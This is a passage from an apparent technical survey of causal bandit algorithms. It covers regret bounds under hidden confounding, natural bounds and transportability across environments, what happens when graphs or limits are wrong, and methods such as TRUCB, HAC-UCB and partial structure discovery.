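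If there are no hidden confounders and the learner starts with enough observational data, the worst-case regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln T}{n_e+n_o}}.$$

An observed sample reduces this bound as much as an experimental one does. The number of arms, $K$, does not appear in the bound because each observed sample helps estimate every arm. For standard UCB, the bound is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T/(n_e+n_o)}$ even if all $n_e+n_o$ samples are experimental.

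Hidden confounders add a regret term of order $\sqrt{K_1T\ln T/n_e}$, where $K_1$ is the number of variables for which the learner has no valid adjustment set and $n_e$ is the number of experimental samples per round. Suppose there are 50 arms, and each round provides one experimental sample and nine observational samples. Without the common factor $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, the main term is 0.32, compared with 7.1 for standard UCB with one experimental sample. If five variables lack a valid adjustment set, they add 2.2, which more observational samples would not reduce.

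The theory also assumes that the estimate from every invalid adjustment set is wrong by at least some minimum amount. A set whose estimate is only slightly wrong could pass the test for a long time. In simulations, BA-UCB had lower regret than standard UCB and CN-UCB, which first searches for the reward's parents.

### Limits from records that cannot identify an effect

Even when a hidden confounder rules out an exact estimate, records can still limit an arm's mean. Consider a binary treatment X and a reward of 0 or 1. Setting X to x changes nothing for people who would have received x anyway, so their recorded rewards still apply. Everyone else's reward under x is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. Hence

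$$P(X{=}x, Y{=}1) \;\le\; \mu_{do(X=x)} \;\le\; P(X{=}x, Y{=}1) + P(X{\ne}x).$$

These limits are called the natural bounds. In the running example, they limited the means of do(X=0) and do(X=1) when applied to data from the arms that set Z.

In Park and Lee's clinic, where patients' age is hidden, 80% of patients receive treatment 1, and 30% of all patients receive it and recover. The mean of do(X=1) is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5. None of the 20% who receive treatment 0 recover, but the other 80% might have recovered on it, so the mean of do(X=0) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. The true means are 0.3 and 0.4, respectively.

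More records would not narrow these ranges, because each is as wide as the share of people who received the other treatment. These bounds alone also cannot eliminate either arm using passive records of a single treatment, because the upper limit for one treatment is at least the share of people who received the other, and the other's lower limit is at most that share.

The limits can still reduce exploration. If $u_a$ is the upper limit on arm $a$'s mean, the learner can cap the arm's UCB index:

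$$\min\left\{\hat\mu_a + \text{margin},\; u_a\right\}.$$

The clinic's records would also fit a model in which 70% of patients recover under do(X=0) and 30% under do(X=1). The learner cannot rule out either arm in advance, but the index of do(X=1) is capped at 0.5. The index of do(X=0) almost always stays at or above 0.7, so the learner hardly ever returns to do(X=1). Without the cap, the UCB1 bound allows up to 465 plays of do(X=1) in 10,000 rounds.

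### Eliminating arms before the first round

To eliminate an arm outright, the learner needs limits from different conditions. Park and Lee give an example with arrows B → A, A → Y and B → Y, and a hidden confounder of A and Y. The POMISs are {B} and {A, B}, which gives six arms. In an earlier experiment, somebody set B to each value and recorded A and the reward. The natural bounds apply separately to the records for each value of B:

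| Arm | Share of records with this A | Share with this A and a reward of 1 | Limits on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A=0, B=0) | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.168 to 1 |
| do(A=1, B=0) | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 to 1 |
| do(A=0, B=1) | 0.503 | 0.296 | 0.296 to 0.794 |
| do(A=1, B=1) | 0.498 | 0.294 | 0.294 to 0.796 |

Since do(A=1, B=0) has a mean reward of at least 0.833, the learner can discard the last two arms without playing them. Their true means are 0.545 and 0.59, and every arm that sets B to 0 has a true mean of 1.

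The experiment took place in another environment, where A may respond to B differently. It therefore gives no useful limits on the expected rewards of do(B=0) and do(B=1), so the learner keeps both arms. The difference does not affect arms that set A, because setting A replaces the equation that normally determines A.

### Bounds from other environments

The best arm in one place may be the worst in another. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* gives an example in which data from Houston guides treatment in Boston. In a simplified version, a drug X helps only patients without a hidden trait U, while patients with the trait do well only without the drug. If 40% of Houston's patients have the trait, 60% do well on the drug and 40% without it. If 70% of Boston's patients have it, the figures are 30% and 70%. (The published equations also include a second drug that would make the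 first useless in both cities, but the published success rates match this simpler version.)

To transfer data safely, the learner must mark every variable whose equation or hidden causes may differ between the source of the data and the target environment. The learner assumes that every unmarked variable behaves the same way in both.

An arm's mean in the target then splits into factors, one for each group of variables that hidden confounders connect. A source can supply a factor if none of the factor's variables is marked for that source. In one of Park and Lee's examples, passive records from one environment show how C responds to A and B, and an experiment that set A and C in another environment shows how B and the reward behave. The two sources together give the exact mean of do(A=a) in the target, which neither gives alone. If no source supplies a factor exactly, natural bounds may still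 limit it.

Interventions that are impossible in the target can also help. Lifting a restriction never lowers the best achievable reward, so an upper bound on the best arm's reward without the restriction also applies to every permitted arm. In another example, this lowers the upper bound on a permitted arm's reward from 0.807 to 0.770.

Park and Lee's algorithm, TRUCB, discards every arm whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit, and caps the indices of the rest. It also uses the limits to narrow the margins, because rewards of 0 or 1 vary less when their mean is near either end. Let $b_a$ be arm $a$'s cap, $\sigma_a^2$ the largest value of $\mu(1-\mu)$ for any mean within its limits, K the number of arms kept, and $L = \ln(2KT^2)$. If all the limits are valid, and there are at least K rounds,

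$$R_T \le \sum_a\Delta_a + L\sum_{\substack{a:\,\Delta_a>0\\ b_a\ge\mu^*}}\left(\frac{32\sigma_a^2}{\Delta_a}+\frac83\right)+1.$$

The sums include only the arms kept. An inferior arm whose cap is below the best mean adds nothing to the logarithmic term, so regret stops growing if every inferior arm has such a cap. The bound is otherwise loose. In the example with A and B, it is about 456 at T = 10,000, compared with 527 for UCB1 on all six arms.

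In their later paper, Park and Lee corrected the conditions for the bounds in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, changed the index and replaced the experimental results. The table shows the regret after 10,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, with the number of arms in brackets. Task 1 is the example with A and B.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, all arms | 247.1 (9) | 67.1 (3) | 248.6 (27) |
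| UCB1, POMIS arms | 94.8 (6) | 67.1 (3) | 132.7 (7) |
| New index, POMIS arms, no earlier data | 38.1 (6) | 63.8 (3) | 74.1 (7) |
| TRUCB | 13.0 (4) | 55.4 (3) | 32.2 (4) |

The third row separates the benefit of the earlier data from the benefit of the new index. In tasks 1 and 3, the new index accounts for more than half of the improvement over UCB1 on the POMIS arms. Using the earlier data to discard arms accounts for the rest, and still cuts regret by more than half.

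Valid limits can also increase regret, as they did in Task 2, where no arm can be discarded. Without the limit from forbidden interventions, TRUCB's regret was 123.9, almost twice as high as with no earlier data. The worst arm had a cap of 0.145 and the best arm a cap of 0.100, so the caps initially led the learner to favor the worst arm. Adding the limit from forbidden interventions lowered both caps to 0.096 and regret to 55.4.

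In these simulations, the learner knew the exact source distributions, and the source and target had identical equations. The simulations therefore show how much valid limits help, but do not test what happens when the limits are wrong.

### When a limit is wrong

An invalid limit can make the learner permanently discard the best arm. Suppose that in task 1 the reward also responds differently in the target, but the learner has not marked this difference. When B = 0, the reward now equals 1 in half of the rounds. When B = 1, it equals 1 in 90% of rounds if A = 0 and in 10% if A = 1. The best arm is do(A=0, B=1), with a mean of 0.9, but the learner has discarded it. None of the four remaining arms has a mean much above 0.5, so the learner loses about 0.4 per round, or 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. More data cannot correct the mistake, because the learner never plays the discarded arm. A cap that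 is too low can also stop the learner from playing an arm that stays on the list.

Limits can also be wrong because the learner has too few records. With 1,000 records for each value of B, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of about 0.043 on each share. With this margin included, the lower limit on do(A=1, B=0) falls from 0.833 to 0.790 and the upper limit on do(A=1, B=1) rises from 0.796 to 0.839, so the learner could no longer discard do(A=1, B=1). It would need about 5,500 records for each value of B to discard that arm.

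Rewards from the arms that remain on the list can reveal the problem. In the altered version of task 1, the average reward from do(A=1, B=0) would settle near 0.5, below its supposed lower limit of 0.833. A learner that checked for this would then restore the discarded arms and remove the caps, but TRUCB does not include such a check.

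## When the graph is wrong

A wrong graph, like a wrong limit, can lead the learner to discard the best arm, but only some errors carry this risk. If the graph includes an arrow that doesn't exist in the real system, the true model still fits the graph, because the arrow's effect can be zero. Pruning then still keeps a best arm, and the only harm is that the learner has more arms to explore. If the graph omits a real arrow, it may exclude the true model, and pruning may then discard every best arm.

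The table shows the effects of different graph errors in the running example over 10,000 rounds. The first three figures are UCB1 bounds, and the last is the actual loss.

| Error in the graph | Arms kept | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | do(Z=0), do(Z=1), do(X=0), do(X=1) | At most 467 |
| False confounder of Z and Y | The same four and do() | At most 653 |
| False arrow from Z to Y | do(Z=0), do(Z=1) and the four arms that set both variables | At most 839 |
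| Missing confounder of X and Y | do(X=0), do(X=1) | 4,000 |

In the last row, the learner loses 0.4 per round forever. Nothing in its rewards looks unusual, because both of its arms average 0.5. A reversed arrow combines both kinds of error because it adds a false arrow and removes a true one.

### The same mistake with conditional interventions

C4, the algorithm that finds the mGISS, assumes no hidden confounders. On the chain Z → A → Y, it drops Z because every path from Z to the reward Y passes through A. But if a hidden cause affects both A and Y, the learner must keep Z.

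The running example, with A in place of X, shows why. Z carries no information about U, so every rule that sets A from Z has a mean reward of 0.5, compared with 0.9 for do(Z=0). A rule for A can match how often A takes each value under do(Z=0), but not the correlation between A and U that produces the high reward. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* leaves this case to future work.

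*Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024) gives a version without noise. In its chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to Y$, do($X_1$=1) earns 1 every time, while fixing $X_2$ at either value earns 0.5. A rule that sets $X_2$ from $X_1$ earns no more than that.

### Testing for a missing arrow

Leaving an arrow out of the graph implies that certain quantities are equal, which the learner can check. If Z has no direct effect on the reward Y, then do(X=1, Z=0) and do(X=1, Z=1) have the same mean reward. A difference between them would show that the graph is missing an arrow from Z to Y.

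The learner can find a missing confounder of X and Y by comparing rounds in which X happened to be 1 with rounds in which it set X to 1. Elahi and colleagues use this "do-see" test while holding the other parents of both variables fixed. In the running example with Z held at 0, the reward is 1 in 90% of rounds if X happens to be 1, but in only 50% if the learner sets X to 1. If Z varied naturally instead, both figures would be 50% and the test would miss the confounder.

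Data collected without intervening can also reveal this confounder. When X is 1, the reward is 1 in 90% of the rounds with Z = 0 and 10% of those with Z = 1. Without a confounder, Z would not help predict the reward once X was known. However, if the data covered only X and the reward, no amount of it could distinguish an effect of X from a hidden common cause.

The learner can also play a discarded arm and compare its average reward with the mean that the graph implies. Without the confounder, the mean of do(Z=0) would be an average of the means of do(X=0) and do(X=1), so it would be 0.5. In 20 plays, do(Z=0) has a 96% chance of giving at least 16 rewards of 1, while an arm with a mean of 0.5 has a 0.6% chance.

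### What a reserve of discarded arms costs

Suppose the learner wants to find any discarded arm that beats its best retained arm by at least g. It plays each arm in the reserve n times, and restores an arm whose average is more than g/2 above the best retained mean, which it knows well by then. By Hoeffding's inequality, it misses such an arm with probability at most $e^{-ng^2/2}$. To keep this below δ, it needs

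$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{g^2}$$

plays of each arm. With δ = 0.01, this is 58 plays for an advantage of 0.4 and 922 for an advantage of 0.1. The cost is n times the sum of the reserve arms' gaps.

If the graph is right, the reserved plays may lose little reward. In the earlier unconfounded chain, the best arm, do(X=1), has a mean of 0.7 and do(Z=0) has a mean of 0.62. If do(Z=1) has a mean of 0.38, the two arms that set Z have gaps of 0.08 and 0.32, so playing each 58 times loses about 23 in expected reward. If the graph is missing the confounder in the running example, the same reserve avoids most of the loss of 4,000 over 10,000 rounds. The reserve is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a confounder is more than about 0.6%.

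A one-time reserve cannot detect a change that comes later. The learner could instead use 1% of all rounds to test the two arms, which would add 0.002 regret per round in the unconfounded chain. This is only 20 over 10,000 rounds, but it grows linearly. A reserve that grows with $\ln T$ avoids linear regret but detects changes more slowly.

In a large graph, testing every discarded arm would take too many rounds. The graph with S, T, W, X and Z has 243 arms, of which pruning keeps 16. Playing each of the other 227 arms 58 times would take 13,166 rounds. It makes more sense to add the most plausible missing arrows, prune again, and test only the arms that reappear.

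The learner can also run a plain bandit on the unpruned list in some rounds and compare its average reward with that from the pruned list. This doesn't require guessing which arrow is missing, but the plain bandit needs time to find a good arm, and with billions of arms it would take too long to be useful.

### When C-UCB's assumption fails

C-UCB, which pools rewards across arms, assumes that the observed variables separate the arms from the reward. In other words, once we know the values of those variables, the distribution of the reward does not depend on which arm the learner played. Bilodeau, Wang and Roy (2022), in *Adaptively Exploiting d-Separators with Causal Bandits*, prove that C-UCB can have linear regret when this is false. Their example has a binary observed variable, here called W, and two kinds of arm:

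| Arm | Probability that W = 1 | Mean reward if W = 0 | Mean reward if W = 1 | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3/4 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| Second | 7/8 | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/8 |

C-UCB keeps one average for each value of W. However often it plays each arm, the average for W = 1 approaches a value of at least 4/6, and the average for W = 0 approaches a value of at most 2/6. It therefore settles on the second arm, which makes W equal to 1 more often. The first arm's expected reward is higher by 1/24, so C-UCB loses about 417 in expected reward over the next 10,000 rounds. The theorem guarantees a smaller long-run loss, at least 1/120 per round, because its proof counts only some of the rounds. Changing the width of the confidence margins doesn't help, and neither does knowing exactly how each arm affects W. The argument extends to C-TS and C-UCB-2.

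Some hidden confounders do not violate the assumption. Suppose A affects the reward only through W, and a hidden cause affects A and the reward but not W. If the learner sets A in every round, the hidden cause no longer links A to the reward, so C-UCB is safe as long as do() is not one of its available actions. In the running example, the hidden cause affects the intermediate variable itself, so excluding do() is not enough.

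Bilodeau and colleagues combine C-UCB with a test in an algorithm called HAC-UCB:

1. Play all arms equally often for about $4\sqrt{T}$ rounds, and estimate how often each arm produces each setting of the observed variables. If the probabilities supplied in advance are too far from these estimates, replace them.
2. Play all arms equally often for about another $\sqrt{T}$ rounds.
3. Before each later round, compare every arm's ordinary UCB index with its C-UCB index.
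4. If the two agree within a margin for every arm, play C-UCB. Otherwise switch to ordinary UCB permanently.

At T = 10,000, the forced plays take about 500 rounds. With an average gap of 0.4, they add about 200 to the regret.

K is the number of arms and J is the number of settings of the observed variables. If the assumption holds and the supplied probabilities are accurate enough, the regret of HAC-UCB is of order $\sqrt{JT}$, as for C-UCB. Otherwise, it is at most of order $T^{3/4}\sqrt{KJ}$, again ignoring logarithms. This guarantees sublinear regret, but for two arms and two settings, the bound with the theorem's constants falls below T only after about $10^{11}$ rounds.

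The simulations are more encouraging. When the assumption held, HAC-UCB did as well as C-UCB, and adding arms did not raise its regret. When the assumption failed, C-UCB and C-UCB-2 had linear regret, while HAC-UCB detected the failure and switched. It still did worse than ordinary UCB because it had spent rounds on the false assumption before switching.

### The price of adapting

No algorithm can get the full benefit of the assumption when it holds and also match ordinary UCB's worst-case guarantee when it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this, and Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits: The Pareto Optimal Frontier of Adaptivity*, work out the exact trade-off, apart from constants and logarithms. If an algorithm's worst-case regret is $R_1$ when the assumption holds and $R_2$ over all problems, then

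$$R_1R_2 \gtrsim KT,$$

unless $R_2$ is already proportional to T.

A rough argument explains the product. Suppose the assumption holds and every inferior arm has a gap of Δ. A learner with regret $R_1$ plays the inferior arms about $R_1/\Delta$ times, so it plays at least one of them only about $R_1/(K\Delta)$ times. Suppose instead that this arm's rewards are high enough to make it the best by Δ, but its effect on the observed variables is the same. Only plays of that arm can reveal the change, and the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ of them. If Δ is slightly below $K/R_1$, the learner plays the arm too rarely to detect the change, and its regret is about $\Delta T$, or $KT/R_1$.

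For 729 arms, four settings and a million rounds, the leading terms are:

| Method | Regret if the assumption holds | Regret if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| C-UCB | 2,000 | Can be proportional to T |
| Dynamic balancing, tuned for the first case | 2,000 | 364,500 |
| Dynamic balancing, tuned as a compromise | 9,000 | 81,000 |
| Ordinary UCB | 27,000 | 27,000 |

Dynamic balancing is a master algorithm that chooses between C-UCB and UCB in each round. It is similar to regret balancing, but keeps the two algorithms' scaled regret bounds roughly equal instead of their estimated regrets. If one algorithm's average reward is too low to be consistent with its bound, the master suspends it, but can bring it back later. This avoids a problem with HAC-UCB, which can stay with C-UCB for too long before its single, permanent switch. Dynamic balancing's worst-case regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, compared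 with $T^{3/4}$ for HAC-UCB.

The learner may also have the wrong parent distributions. Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no information about how the arms affect the observed variables can't achieve regret below the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, even if the separation assumption holds. Approximate knowledge is enough for C-UCB if the errors for each arm add up to at most about $\sqrt{J/T}$, which is 0.02 with four settings and 10,000 rounds. But estimating a distribution this accurately takes on the order of $T$ samples per arm, so learning the distributions during the experiment would use too many rounds.

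### Linear models that drift

Even when the graph is right, the strengths of its effects can change. In *Robust Causal Bandits for Linear Models*, Yan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) study linear models with soft interventions in which the weights depart from their usual values in some rounds. They show that about $T^{1/(2L)}$ such rounds can be enough to give existing algorithms linear regret, where T is the total number of rounds and L is the length of the longest path in the graph. With L = 3 and T = 100,000, that is about seven rounds.

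A few corrupted rounds can matter because optimistic algorithms rely heavily on rare observations. If a variable's parents have seldom taken a certain combination of values, one corrupted round with that combination can greatly shift the estimated weights. The error then spreads along the paths to the reward. The paper's algorithm, Robust-LCB, uses weighted regression to limit the influence of such rounds and widens its confidence sets to allow for the remaining error.

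Let C measure the total deviation, for example the number of affected rounds for the worst-affected variable multiplied by the largest change in its weights. With N variables and at most d parents each, the regret is at most of order

$$d^{L-1/2}\left(\sqrt{NT}+NC\right).$$

For N = 10 and T = 100,000, the first term in the brackets is 1,000. A total deviation of 6 adds 60, and a deviation of 100 doubles the bound. Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows in proportion to C, so no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

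The learner must know an upper limit on C in advance, and the method doesn't correct a wrong graph. A missing arrow amounts to a weight that is wrong in every round, so C would grow in proportion to T, and the regret bound would also grow linearly with T.

### Keeping every plausible graph

A learner with several candidate graphs can prune the arms using each graph separately and keep every arm that remains under at least one of them. If the true graph is among the candidates, the combined list contains a best arm. In the running example, a learner that is sure of the solid arrows but unsure whether hidden confounders link Z or X to the reward would keep five arms. Its UCB1 regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 653, compared with 1,397 for all nine arms. *The Minimal Search Space for Conditional Causal Bandits* recommends the same approach for C4.

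Candidate graphs often come from observational data. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, so tests of independence cannot tell them apart. For example, Z → X → Y and Z ← X → Y are Markov equivalent. Confusing these two graphs is harmless, because {X} is the only POMIS in both.

In *Towards Structural Causal Bandits with Non-Manipulable Variables and Unknown Causal Structure*, Skylitsis and Hulsman learn an equivalence class of graphs from 10,000 passive records, list every graph in it, and combine their POMISs. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, their method's regret matched that of a learner with the true graph when the learned class included the important arrows, and was higher otherwise. The classes were small, and listing every graph becomes impractical in larger ones.

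Park and colleagues (2025) instead work from a partial ancestral graph, a diagram that represents the whole class and leaves undetermined arrowheads open. Their algorithm searches for sets that are possibly optimal in at least one graph in that class. In 2026, Park and Lee corrected some of the graphical conditions, algorithms and proofs, so readers should use the later version.

All these methods depend on the learned class being right. Discovery from independences usually assumes faithfulness, which means that independences arise only from missing arrows, not from effects that cancel out. The running example violates faithfulness because U is a fair coin, which makes X independent of Z and the reward together. A discovery algorithm would therefore conclude that X is connected to nothing.

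### Learning only the arrows that matter

The learner can also use interventions to find out which graph is right. Elahi and colleagues show that it doesn't need the whole graph to find every POMIS. In one of their examples with three variables besides the reward, the POMISs are ∅, {V₁}, {V₂}, {V₃} and {V₁, V₂}:

| Missing confounder | POMISs lost |
|---|---|
| Of V₂ and Y | {V₁}, {V₃} |
| Of V₁ and V₂ | {V₃} |
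| Of V₁ and V₃ | None |

Every confounder of the reward and one of its ancestors matters, because a learner that misses it always leaves out at least one POMIS. A confounder of two other variables matters only if it can change how far hidden influence extends from the reward after some intervention. If the reward has ten ancestors, the learner has to test between 10 and 55 pairs of variables for confounding, depending on the graph.

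The algorithm first finds the reward's ancestors and the solid arrows among them, by fixing random sets of variables and checking which of the others still respond to each other. It then applies the do-see test to the pairs that matter, computes the POMISs, and runs UCB. The rounds needed for discovery grow polynomially with the number of variables, whereas the number of arms grows exponentially. If discovery succeeds, the remaining regret is logarithmic in T.

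This guarantee requires every effect and every confounder to change some probability by at least a known amount. The simulations set this amount to 0.01 and assumed that any value that can occur has a probability of at least 0.05. A single do-see test then takes more than 3 million rounds. The simulations ran for about $10^8$ rounds, and discovery accounted for most of the regret. Learning only the necessary confounders took fewer rounds than learning all of them, but the regret comparison did not include a plain bandit.

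The algorithm also assumes faithfulness under interventions, which the paper's own opening example violates: changing $X_1$ has no effect on the distribution of $X_2$.

### When learning the graph is a waste of rounds

*Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (October 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that finding the reward's parents can conflict with earning reward. In its example, all variables are 0 unless the learner sets them, and k of them are the parents of the reward and of all the other variables. The learner can set k variables at a time. The reward has mean 1 if the learner sets all k parents to 1, and mean 0 otherwise.

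The best arm also makes every other variable equal 1, so playing it doesn't show which variables affect the reward. The arms that would show this give no reward. If a learner's probability of misidentifying the reward's parents falls as fast as $e^{-T^{\alpha}}$, its regret must grow at least as fast as $T^{\alpha}$.

The paper's alternative is to sample arms at random. Suppose there are twenty binary variables, no hidden confounders, and two parents of the reward. An arm that sets all twenty variables at random gives both parents their best values with probability at least 1/4, so among 19 such arms, at least one is optimal with probability above 99%. UCB can run on those 19 arms without identifying the parents. Knowing the graph would reduce the list to four arms, but the regret bounds with and without the graph have the same order apart from logarithms.

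If the learner can set only m of the n variables, and the reward has k ≤ m parents with ℓ values each, the method has regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\,\ell^k\binom{n}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}},$$

again ignoring logarithms. It needs to know k but not which variables are parents. When m is less than k, it has to run UCB on every arm that sets m variables. In simulations with eight variables and one reward parent, modified versions of the paper's algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of ordinary UCB and of a method that finds the parents first. These versions also reused rewards between arms, so random sampling may not explain the whole improvement.

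The two papers do not contradict each other. Elahi and colleagues prove that partial discovery is enough for sublinear regret, but not that it gives the lowest possible regret. Their bound also relies on minimum effect sizes, while the 2025 result covers the worst case over all models without hidden confounders. According to the 2025 paper, the conflict it describes would probably be weaker if every variable kept some randomness whatever its parents did, because playing the best arm would then also show which variables don't matter.

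Hidden confounders make the largest difference. Without hidden confounders, some arm that sets as many variables as possible is always optimal, which is why random sampling works. The running example has hidden confounding, and no arm that sets both variables is optimal, so sampling more such arms would not help.
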